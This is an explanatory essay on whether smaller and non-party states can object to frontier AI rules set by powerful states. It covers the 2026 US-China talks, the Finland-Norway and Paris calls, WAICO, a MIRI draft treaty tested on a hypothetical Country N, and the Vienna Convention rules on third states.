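# Can Smaller and Non-Party States Object to Frontier AI Rules Set by Powerful States?

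## Who is setting frontier AI rules, and what it means to object

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers train them, using very large amounts of computing power, and most of those developers work in the United States or China. An international rule on frontier AI would do little without the agreement of these two governments, but the rule, or the lack of one, would affect everyone else too. This raises an old question in international law about what a state can do about a rule it had little or no part in making. Such a state may have joined an agreement without any real say over its terms, or it may be a *third state*, the legal term for a state that is not a party to a treaty.

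### The situation in late 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI, which the two sides agreed to adopt.) Citing the White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the Dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits, and that its next meeting was due by November. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what one side would have to tell the other.

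The presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a friendly hour-long meeting, their third of the year, that did not resolve the dispute over AI chips and export controls. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The US broadcaster VOA found that no written statement from the talks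 mentions the agreement.

Trump used the same summit to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Back in Washington, however, he told reporters that the United States and China could build safeguards together, and described them as the only leading players in the field, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An Indian commentary, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, warned that a dialogue about strategic stability could grow into an effort to set rules for everyone else. But it added that the two powers compete for markets, which limits how far they can collude and gives countries such as India some leverage. There is little evidence of a duopoly so far, as the two governments have agreed only on a name, a series of talks and a communication channel.

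A powerful state can also set rules alone. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued a directive that kept foreign nationals from using the US developer Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. No other government had voted on the directive or signed any agreement on it. Newsday reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the measure "strictly nationalist".

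Other states have asked for something broader. On 21 September, days before the Washington summit, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
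- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

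Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative and repeated its third demand, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed the statement at its launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (both its president and its prime minister signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The organisers left the statement open for more leaders to endorse. Neither the United States nor China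 signed, and Britain and France were also missing, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. India, Japan and South Korea did not sign either. Several countries with large AI industries therefore sided with neither the two great powers nor the signatories.

France took its own route with the Paris Call for AI safety. Its signatories on 9 November were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four from civil society. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and cites the September Call as groundwork. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's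 Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

No binding global treaty on frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe has a convention on AI that is open to states outside Europe, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit the size of the models anyone may train. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. With a few weeks left, they have not done so.

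### Treaty, custom and non-binding commitment

How a state can object depends on what kind of rule it faces.

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and a party that breaks it faces legal as well as political consequences. Proposals for AI are most often modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties.

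*Customary international law*, or custom, is unwritten. It arises when states generally follow a practice because they accept it as law (*opinio juris*), not just out of habit or convenience. Custom can bind a state that never signed anything, which makes it more worrying than a treaty for an outsider. The unwritten understanding between two leaders that Bessent described after Shenzhen is not custom. It would become custom only if many more states acted on it over time out of a sense of legal duty.

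A *non-binding commitment* is a political promise. A government that breaks one may lose trust or face criticism, but it does not break international law. The Call for Control and the Paris Call are non-binding, as are the two memorandums that the United States and Finland signed on 29 October 2026, one of which covers exports of AI hardware, models and software. MeriTalk noted in *US, Finland Sign Technology, Critical Minerals Agreements* that the memorandums are expressly non-binding and commit neither country to spend money. Governments like such texts because they are quick to conclude and easy to leave. Their wording can also be loose. The Canadian government's version of the Paris Call lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as needing immediate results, whereas the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. In a treaty, such a difference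 could determine whether inspectors are allowed in, and negotiators would have to agree on one authentic text.

As of late 2026, small states have almost no international frontier AI law to object to. They face promises made between other states and the domestic measures of the countries that make the models and chips. Objecting early still matters, because negotiators often turn the vocabulary of non-binding texts into treaty language later. The Tribune urged India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" now, before Washington and Beijing settle both terms and present them to the world as fact.

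### What objecting can mean

People use "object" to mean at least three different acts, and a state may be free to do one but unable to do another.

A state can *refuse to be bound* by a rule. It can decline to sign a treaty, sign but never ratify it, or, for customary law, declare its opposition while the rule is still forming. If the refusal works, the state has no legal duty to follow the rule, but the rule stays in force among the states that accepted it.

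A state can try to *block the rule for everyone*. To do this, it needs a seat in the body that makes the decision, and it also needs a veto, a consensus requirement, or enough allies to form a blocking minority. A state without a seat cannot block the rule, however strong its legal right not to be bound by it.

A state can also try to *stop the rule's effects at home*. Other states may refuse to sell it chips, cut its citizens off from models, or impose sanctions, all without claiming that it has broken any duty. For example, France had no obligation to comply with the June 2026 directive, and there was no treaty that Macron could have declined to sign. French users would still have lost access, because the models belong to an American company under American law. To undo such an effect, a government needs bargaining power, another supplier, or its own model.

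The reason for the objection matters as much as its form. One government may find a rule *too strict* because it wants to build something that the rule forbids. In discussing India's absence from the September Call, The Tribune recalled India's consistent argument that AI governance must not be used to freeze the gap in capability between countries. (India has also stayed out of WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation, but the commentary attributed that to lasting distrust between the two countries.) Another government may find a rule *too weak* because it fears what developers in other countries will do under it. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore gave a similar reason for signing the September Call, saying that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

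The two reasons for objecting call for different remedies. A state that finds the limits too strict gets most of what it wants if others leave it alone. An exemption is worthless to a state that finds them too weak, because it is worried about what other states do. Blocking the rule doesn't help it much either, at least by itself, because that leaves no rule at all. Many governments have both worries. The leaders who signed the September Call asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and a real agreement might well force them to choose between oversight and access.

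### A draft agreement on which to test the law

The September Call sets no thresholds and creates no agency, so it is hard to say exactly what a state would be objecting to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. It contains a full draft treaty with commentary, and is useful here because the treaty has numbers, institutions and an enforcement clause. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. It is a research proposal that no government has adopted, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

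The draft's premise is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the drafters define as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, must not be created anywhere, because a single case could kill everyone. If only cautious countries halted development, the lead would pass to the next developer. Scher and colleagues therefore want a coalition, led by the United States and China, that includes nearly all other states and restrains those that stay out.

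Its central limits apply to training, the computation that produces a model, and are set in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations. Under Article IV, a party may allow training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, whoever trains the model must submit the code and data in advance, use only techniques from an approved list, and obtain written approval from on-site inspectors of both the United States and China, either of which may refuse. The parties ban all training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to *post-training*, the further training of an existing model. A technical body may grant exceptions for activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

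Article V covers hardware, because inspectors cannot count operations in a building they do not know about. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, must be in a declared facility open to monitoring, and parties have 120 days to move their clusters there. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster below the threshold is therefore too slow to be much use for a banned run, provided nobody links several of them together.

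A state that accepts the draft also accepts that others can lower the current limits later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 10²³ in two years, and the limits would have to fall too. The draft restricts research on algorithms to slow this progress. It also lets the Director-General change the thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk, but such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

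That power belongs at first to the two members of the Executive Council, the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, appoints the Director-General, adopts the budget and approves short-notice inspections, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Amendments also need the Council's consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. The Council may grow, and it may invite other parties to join its discussions but not to vote. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies and because a small group can amend the agreement quickly as technology changes. Both points are reasonable, but membership gives an ordinary party duties and access to supervised computing without a vote.

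Non-parties fare worse than parties. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and non-parties are denied access to them. Each party must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent such development in non-party states. Under Article II, the parties are to assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it exceeds the limits of Article IV and the technical body has not authorised it.

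Article XII allows parties to take what the drafters call Protective Actions when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence. Parties may restrict trade and assets, ban visas, and appeal to the UN Security Council. In the extreme case, they may carry out targeted cyber or military operations. According to MIRI's summary, states may use force only in an emergency or after trying the alternatives, and they must limit harm to others, explain themselves publicly, and stop when the targeted activity stops. The Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. The drafters cannot settle in their own text whether international law would permit any of this against a state that never joined.

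The draft is far from current policy. Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins", which does not suggest support for a halt. However, MIRI imagines the two powers reaching such a treaty in stages, and one of the early stages, a secure line of communication between senior officials, looks much like the incident channel agreed in September. The steps that follow, such as advance notice of major training runs and negotiated limits that each side can verify, are a far bigger commitment, and neither government has announced any of them.

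### Country N

Suppose the draft is in force and Country N, an invented state, has stayed outside it. Country N has no frontier developer and no seat on any council, but it owns one cluster of 4,000 H100-class chips. The cluster is worth about $125 million at 2025 prices and is 250 times the size at which the draft requires monitoring. The government wants a language model that works well in the country's own languages, and its engineers plan a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

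An H100 can in theory perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second. In real training, much of that capacity is lost while chips wait for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second is a fair assumption. At that rate, the cluster of 4,000 chips performs 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would take about 22 days to complete 3 × 10²⁴. The table compares the plan with the limits that a party to the draft would face.

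| Training run | Rule for a party | Time on Country N's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed | Less than 2 hours |
| Up to 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model | Allowed; above 10²² FLOP, only with US and Chinese approval | Up to 17 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, new model | Allowed only with US and Chinese approval | Up to 7 days |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, N's planned model | Banned, unless the technical body grants an exception | 22 days |

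N's plan is modest by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took the same amount of computation, and the frontier has advanced considerably since. N can fairly argue that it is trying to catch up with what others already have. The drafters' answer is that algorithms keep improving, so a model trained at that scale in a later year will be more capable than DeepSeek-V3 was, perhaps much more, and nobody can reliably predict before training what a new model will be able to do.

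Joining would not give N its model. N would have to declare the cluster, admit inspectors, and either ask for an exception that Washington or Beijing could veto or settle for something smaller. Further training of an existing open model might serve its languages well enough and would take less than a day. If N stays outside, it has promised nothing, but under the presumption in Article II the parties would treat its language model as an attempt at superintelligence. N would face difficulties even before it trains the model, because Article I allows only parties to own and operate such chips, and N already has 4,000 of them.

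## Who counts as a party

Country N stayed outside the draft agreement, which makes it a third state. It could have had several other statuses under the treaty, each with its own rights and duties. The definitions of these statuses come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. The United States signed that convention but never ratified it, and France and India never joined. Governments and courts still follow most of its rules as customary law.

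### From negotiator to party

| Rank | How a state gets it | What it may do | What it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating state | Helps to draw up and adopt the text | Propose wording and vote on it | Nothing under the treaty |
| Signatory | Signs a treaty that still needs ratification | Ratify later, or announce that it will not | Must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
| Contracting state | Consents to be bound, usually by ratifying | Object to other states' reservations; help decide on amendments, unless the treaty provides otherwise | The signatory's duty until the treaty enters into force, unless that takes unduly long |
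| Party | Has consented, and the treaty is in force for it | Demand that other parties comply | Full performance in good faith |
| Third state | Is not a party | Stay out, or join later if the treaty allows | As a rule, nothing without its consent |

States do not have to move through these categories in order. India helped negotiate the NPT but never signed it, and is a third state to it. A state that did not sign can *accede*, which means joining a treaty that others have already negotiated.

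States that negotiate a treaty have the best chance to change its wording. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless a two-thirds majority chooses a different rule. Adoption settles only the wording, so a state can vote for the text and then decline to sign it, or vote against it and join later.

Signing a treaty creates a much weaker duty than the treaty's own obligations. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Suppose Country N signs the draft agreement and its engineers start their 22-day training run before parliament has voted on ratification. N does not yet have to respect the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a critic would have to show that this run defeats the treaty's purpose.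 The critic could argue that the purpose is to prevent superintelligence anywhere, and that nobody can recall a published model. N could reply that models of this size already exist, so one more does not make the treaty less useful. For a single run at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, N has the better argument. Its argument would be much weaker if it rushed to train the largest model it could before the ban applied.

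A signatory can also end this duty by announcing that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, but in May 2002 it told the UN Secretary-General that it had no such intention and therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature.

### Drafting the membership clause

The negotiators of each treaty decide who can reach these ranks and what extra rights some members get. The NPT, the best-known example, divides its parties into two classes. A *nuclear-weapon state* is one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons on to anyone and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, for which the treaty sets no deadline. All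 other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections, but they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

India objected to the division itself. In 1965, it and seven other non-aligned states had called for an acceptable balance of obligations between the nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In India's view, the finished treaty let five states keep and enlarge their arsenals while everyone else gave up the option for good. India refused to sign, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The tests didn't change India's legal position because they came after the cut-off date. India can join only if it gives up its weapons or the parties amend the treaty.

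The argument for a fixed date is serious. If a nuclear test earned a state the higher rank, ambitious governments would have a reason to carry one out, and the treaty would encourage what it was meant to prevent. The drawback is a permanent inequality that favours the states that had already built the weapons. An AI agreement that reserved rights for countries whose developers had trained a model above a certain size by a certain date would have the same advantage and drawback. India would probably object to that division too.

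The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it. Those states took part in that year's session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and appeared in IAEA lists of countries with power or research reactors. The negotiators wanted all the states most able to test to join, because a ban would mean little without them. But this also means that any one of the 44 can keep the treaty out of force by not ratifying it.

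India did not want the power to block the treaty. Its negotiators argued that other states had no right to make India's ratification a condition of entry into force without its consent, and they saw the clause as pressure to join. India blocked consensus in Geneva, but the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 with India's ratification still required. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not. More than 170 other states had ratified, but the treaty could not enter into force until all nine did.

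However, refusing to ratify can block only the treaty's legal force. A preparatory commission already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and an objecting state cannot shut it down this way.

The drafters of an AI agreement would face the same choice. If they required ratification by the United States and China before it took effect, either country could block it. If they added the main suppliers of chips and chip-making equipment, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could each block it too. A longer list gives more states this power but makes it more likely that the agreement never takes effect. Country N would probably not be on any such list.

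### WAICO and the Council of Europe convention

Two agreements on AI already have membership clauses. The newer one founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, People's Republic of China, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (360.ru) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the signatories, along with smaller states such as Laos and Lesotho. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the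 end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

By November the total was 38, and the Chinese foreign ministry called all of them founding members. The Vienna Convention has no such category, and most of the 38 had so far only signed. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). Three days later, a ministry spokesman said that China had been the first to ratify and that preparations to set up the organisation were continuing (第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). It is less clear when the agreement itself takes effect.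 Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November, but this is also the date it gives for the Russian decree, so it may apply only to the decree.

These announcements and press reports do not reproduce the agreement or give its rules on admission, voting and exit, so they don't show whether Lesotho could vote on every question or whether its vote would count as much as China's. A year before the signing, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a proposal with voting rights for companies and a "tiered and phased membership pathway". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the signed agreement mentions neither feature.

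A vote in WAICO might give a state some say over the organisation's work, which includes harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another and supporting open-source development, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement adds common approaches to governance and safe development, for civilian purposes only. Neither account suggests that WAICO could cap training runs. Joining also does not seem to commit a state to one camp, since Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement in July and the Call for Control in September.

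The other agreement is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Its members, the EU, and the outside states that took part in the negotiations may sign the convention. Any other state can accede only after the convention is in force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites it with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

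So a seat at the negotiations mattered a good deal, and few countries outside Europe had one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts eleven non-member states that negotiated the text. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Both would need an invitation to become parties, as would China and Country N.

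The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. It had not entered into force by the end of 2025. Unlike the CTBT, it does not require any particular state to ratify, so a large state that disliked the text could not stop it from taking effect for the others. Iceland, San Marino and Andorra could meet the requirement for three Council of Europe members.

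### Taiwan, the European Union and companies

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so an agreement that controls AI hardware could hardly work without Taiwan. But Taiwan has had no seat at the UN since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative. Most treaties admit only states, and in practice Beijing's objection keeps Taiwan out of most of them.

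Governments have worked around this in other fields by admitting Taiwan under a label that leaves its statehood open. The convention on tuna and similar species in the western and central Pacific allows a *fishing entity* to declare in writing that it accepts the convention's regime. Taiwan has done so. It is not a contracting party, but as Chinese Taipei it takes part in the fisheries commission's decisions and must follow its rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits any *separate customs territory* that runs its own trade policy, and Taiwan joined on that basis as a full voting member in January 2002, three weeks after China.

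Nuclear inspections offer a less attractive precedent. Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, before it lost its UN seat. IAEA inspectors still check its nuclear material under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan has no seat in the agency. An AI agreement could similarly send inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories without giving Taiwan a vote on what they look for. Or the drafters could create a status with a vote, such as "chip-producing economy". China would have to tolerate that, as it did in the WTO and the fisheries commission, where it had its own reasons for wanting the organisation to work. Such a status is less likely in WAICO, because China's government is the depositary of its founding agreement and Taipei would have to deliver any instrument of acceptance to Beijing.

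The European Union is not a state, but many modern treaties allow it to become a party. In June 2025, the European Commission proposed that the EU conclude the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). When a treaty admits the EU, its drafters have to decide how many votes it gets. Under the UN climate convention, the EU casts one vote for each member state that is a party, up to 27, and may not vote if any of those states votes separately. The nonprofit KEI (2024) noted in a comparison of treaties that the EU has a single vote in the assembly of the Marrakesh Treaty, which makes books more accessible to blind readers.

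For a small EU member, the vote in Brussels may be the more important one. An agreement that the EU concludes binds all its member states under EU law, even those that never ratified it. The member governments usually approve such agreements by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Latvia could therefore be outvoted on an AI agreement and still have to apply it.

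AI companies own the models and most of the computing power that an agreement would regulate, but they cannot be parties to a treaty between states. In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that Iran's oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was not a treaty, because it was an agreement between a government and a foreign corporation. States normally apply treaty rules to companies through national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, each party must authorise and continually supervise the space activities of its private companies, and is internationally responsible for them.

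Under that method, most of the work on frontier AI falls to the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that each has to govern models built abroad, by companies "it cannot license or tax". Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A treaty could help these states by obliging the developers' home governments to require evaluations. Without that obligation, a state may be a party in good standing and still have no authority over any frontier developer.

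Companies influence what governments agree to. Some signed the Paris Call alongside governments, and such mixed lists can make companies look like equals of states. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still decide what goes on the agenda, what the text contains and how to carry it out. States could change that, because nothing in international law prevents them from giving private bodies a vote inside an organisation. Each member of the International Labour Organization sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote individually. If an AI organisation gave developers votes in this way, the extra votes would go mostly to the countries that already lead the field, unless people who use the models or bear their risks also got votes.

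### Being a party and having a vote

At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), but a seat may come with very little power. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* includes a list by the legal scholars Posner and Sykes of ways organisations vary their members' influence. Votes may be equal or weighted, and a decision may need anything from a simple majority to consensus. Some organisations sort states with similar interests into separate bodies that must each approve a resolution. An equal vote on recommendations also gives a state less power than a small share of the votes on binding rules.

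Party status does not guarantee any of these votes. The Antarctic Treaty has parties that attend its meetings but take no part in the decisions, and the MIRI draft leaves the main decisions to a two-member Executive Council. Under the NPT, every party votes on amendments, but approval requires a majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that has a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the amendment is circulated. Most of the Board's 35 members are elected for two years, so a small state may hold a veto only until its term ends. An ordinary party without a seat on the Board has one vote among 191, but even if it is outvoted, an amendment binds it only if it ratifies the amendment.

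## Whether a treaty can bind a state that never joined it

Unlike a party that loses a vote, Country N never agreed to the treaty, so as a rule the treaty cannot bind it. The Latin maxim for this rule is *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, meaning that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. Articles 34 to 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* codify it. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the articles, explained most of its choices in a 1966 commentary.

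### The five articles

Under the general rule in Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, however many states have joined and however important the subject. In 1929 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, refused to apply a general convention on navigable rivers to Poland, which had never ratified it.

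Under Article 35, a treaty provision creates a duty for a third state only if the parties intend it to and the third state expressly accepts that duty in writing. Neither silence nor a friendly speech is enough. The Commission's draft required express acceptance, and governments later added that it must be in writing. In the Commission's analysis, the duty rests on a second agreement between the third state and the parties.

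A state outside a treaty can also accept part of a provision. Article 435 of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles described the old customs-free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva as out of date. Switzerland, which was not a party, sent France a note that accepted the article on certain conditions and made clear that it did not agree to abolish the zones. France later argued that Article 435 had abolished them anyway. In 1932 the Permanent Court ruled that the article bound Switzerland only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it in the note.

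A non-party state can acquire rights more easily than duties. Under Article 36, the parties must intend to give a right to a particular state, a group of states or all states, and the beneficiary must assent. But the law presumes assent unless there is some sign to the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise, so a state that does nothing can gain a right but not a duty. The law treats rights differently because a state can always decline to use them.

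The parties must intend to give a right, however, and not just a benefit. A preamble expressing the hope that AI will serve all humanity gives N nothing to claim. The Commission's members disagreed about whether such a right exists at once or is only an offer until the outside state accepts it, but they concluded that the two theories would almost always have the same result. The parties may also attach conditions. If they offered every state access to supervised computing on condition that it admitted inspectors, N could accept both or neither.

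Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, neither side can change or cancel it without the other's consent, unless they agreed otherwise. The parties can change or withdraw a third state's right without its consent, unless it is established that they meant the right to be irrevocable or to need that consent for any change. An earlier draft protected every such right unless the treaty showed that it was revocable. Some governments complained that this gave outsiders a veto, and the Commission reversed the presumption. An outsider that wants a lasting right should therefore have the treaty state that the right is irrevocable.

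Under the rule on obligations, a non-party that accepts a treaty obligation may find it harder to leave than a party would. A party to the NPT may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Suppose N stays outside the MIRI draft but promises in an exchange of letters to respect the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Unless the letters include a way out, N will need the parties' consent to end that promise.

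Finally, Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming binding on non-party states as customary law, in which case their duty comes from custom and not from the treaty. The Commission's example was the Hague Conventions on land warfare, whose rules the Nuremberg tribunal held to be generally binding.

### Treaties said to hold against everyone

The convention has one special case, for aggressor states. Article 75 preserves obligations that a treaty places on such a state, provided they follow from measures taken in conformity with the UN Charter. Aggression here means the use of armed force, so training a language model would not qualify.

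Some lawyers believe there is a much wider exception, the *objective regime*. This is a treaty that gives a place a legal status every state must respect, including states that never joined. The usual examples are treaties that neutralise or demilitarise a territory, or that open an international river or canal to all ships. Demilitarising an island would achieve little if a state outside the treaty could lawfully build a naval base there.

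Humphrey Waldock, who prepared the Commission's drafts, proposed an article on such regimes in 1964. Under it, a state that did not protest within a set number of years would have counted as accepting the regime. Some members supported the idea and cited the Antarctic Treaty as a recent example. Others agreed that some treaties end up affecting everyone, but thought the ordinary rules explained this well enough, since outsiders had either taken up a right that the parties offered to all or become bound by a custom that grew out of the treaty. The Commission left the article out because it doubted that states would generally accept it. Scholars still argue about the doctrine, but an outsider can fairly point out that the convention's drafters considered it and left it out.

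Even if the doctrine is accepted, it would be hard to apply to AI. The classic regimes concern a particular territory or waterway, and the states that created them usually had some authority over it. A limit on computation would apply inside N's own data centre, where the United States and China have no authority. Supporters of a limit could reply that everyone has an interest in the rule because superintelligence endangers everyone. That is a good reason to want N's consent, but it does not show that the parties can bind N without it.

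### Antarctica and Malaysia's objection

The Antarctic Treaty shows how a small group of states can run a regime for decades over outsiders' objections. Twelve states signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959, United Nations Treaty Series), which reserves the area south of 60° South for peaceful purposes, bans nuclear explosions there, and leaves existing territorial claims unresolved. Under the treaty, the original twelve keep their votes permanently. Any UN member may accede, but it can vote only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by running a station. Every measure needs the approval of all voting states.

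In Article X of the Antarctic Treaty, each party promises to make "appropriate efforts, consistent with the Charter of the United Nations" to see that no one acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. "No one" includes states that never joined, but only the parties make the promise. If a non-party planned to test a weapon there, each party would have to use lawful means to try to prevent it. The non-party would not be breaking the treaty, though it might be breaking some other rule of international law.

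In 1983 Malaysia, together with Antigua and Barbuda, got Antarctica onto the UN General Assembly's agenda for the first time. The Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983) contains their opening speeches. Malaysia's delegate, Zainal Abidin, said that most states would find "accession without representation" to the Antarctic Treaty extremely difficult to accept, and that they could not afford the research that would earn them a vote. He also complained that the voting parties were negotiating rules for mining in closed meetings. Antigua's delegate said his government did not want to tear up the treaty. Both countries wanted a share in the decisions, which they could not get through their legal freedom to ignore the treaty.

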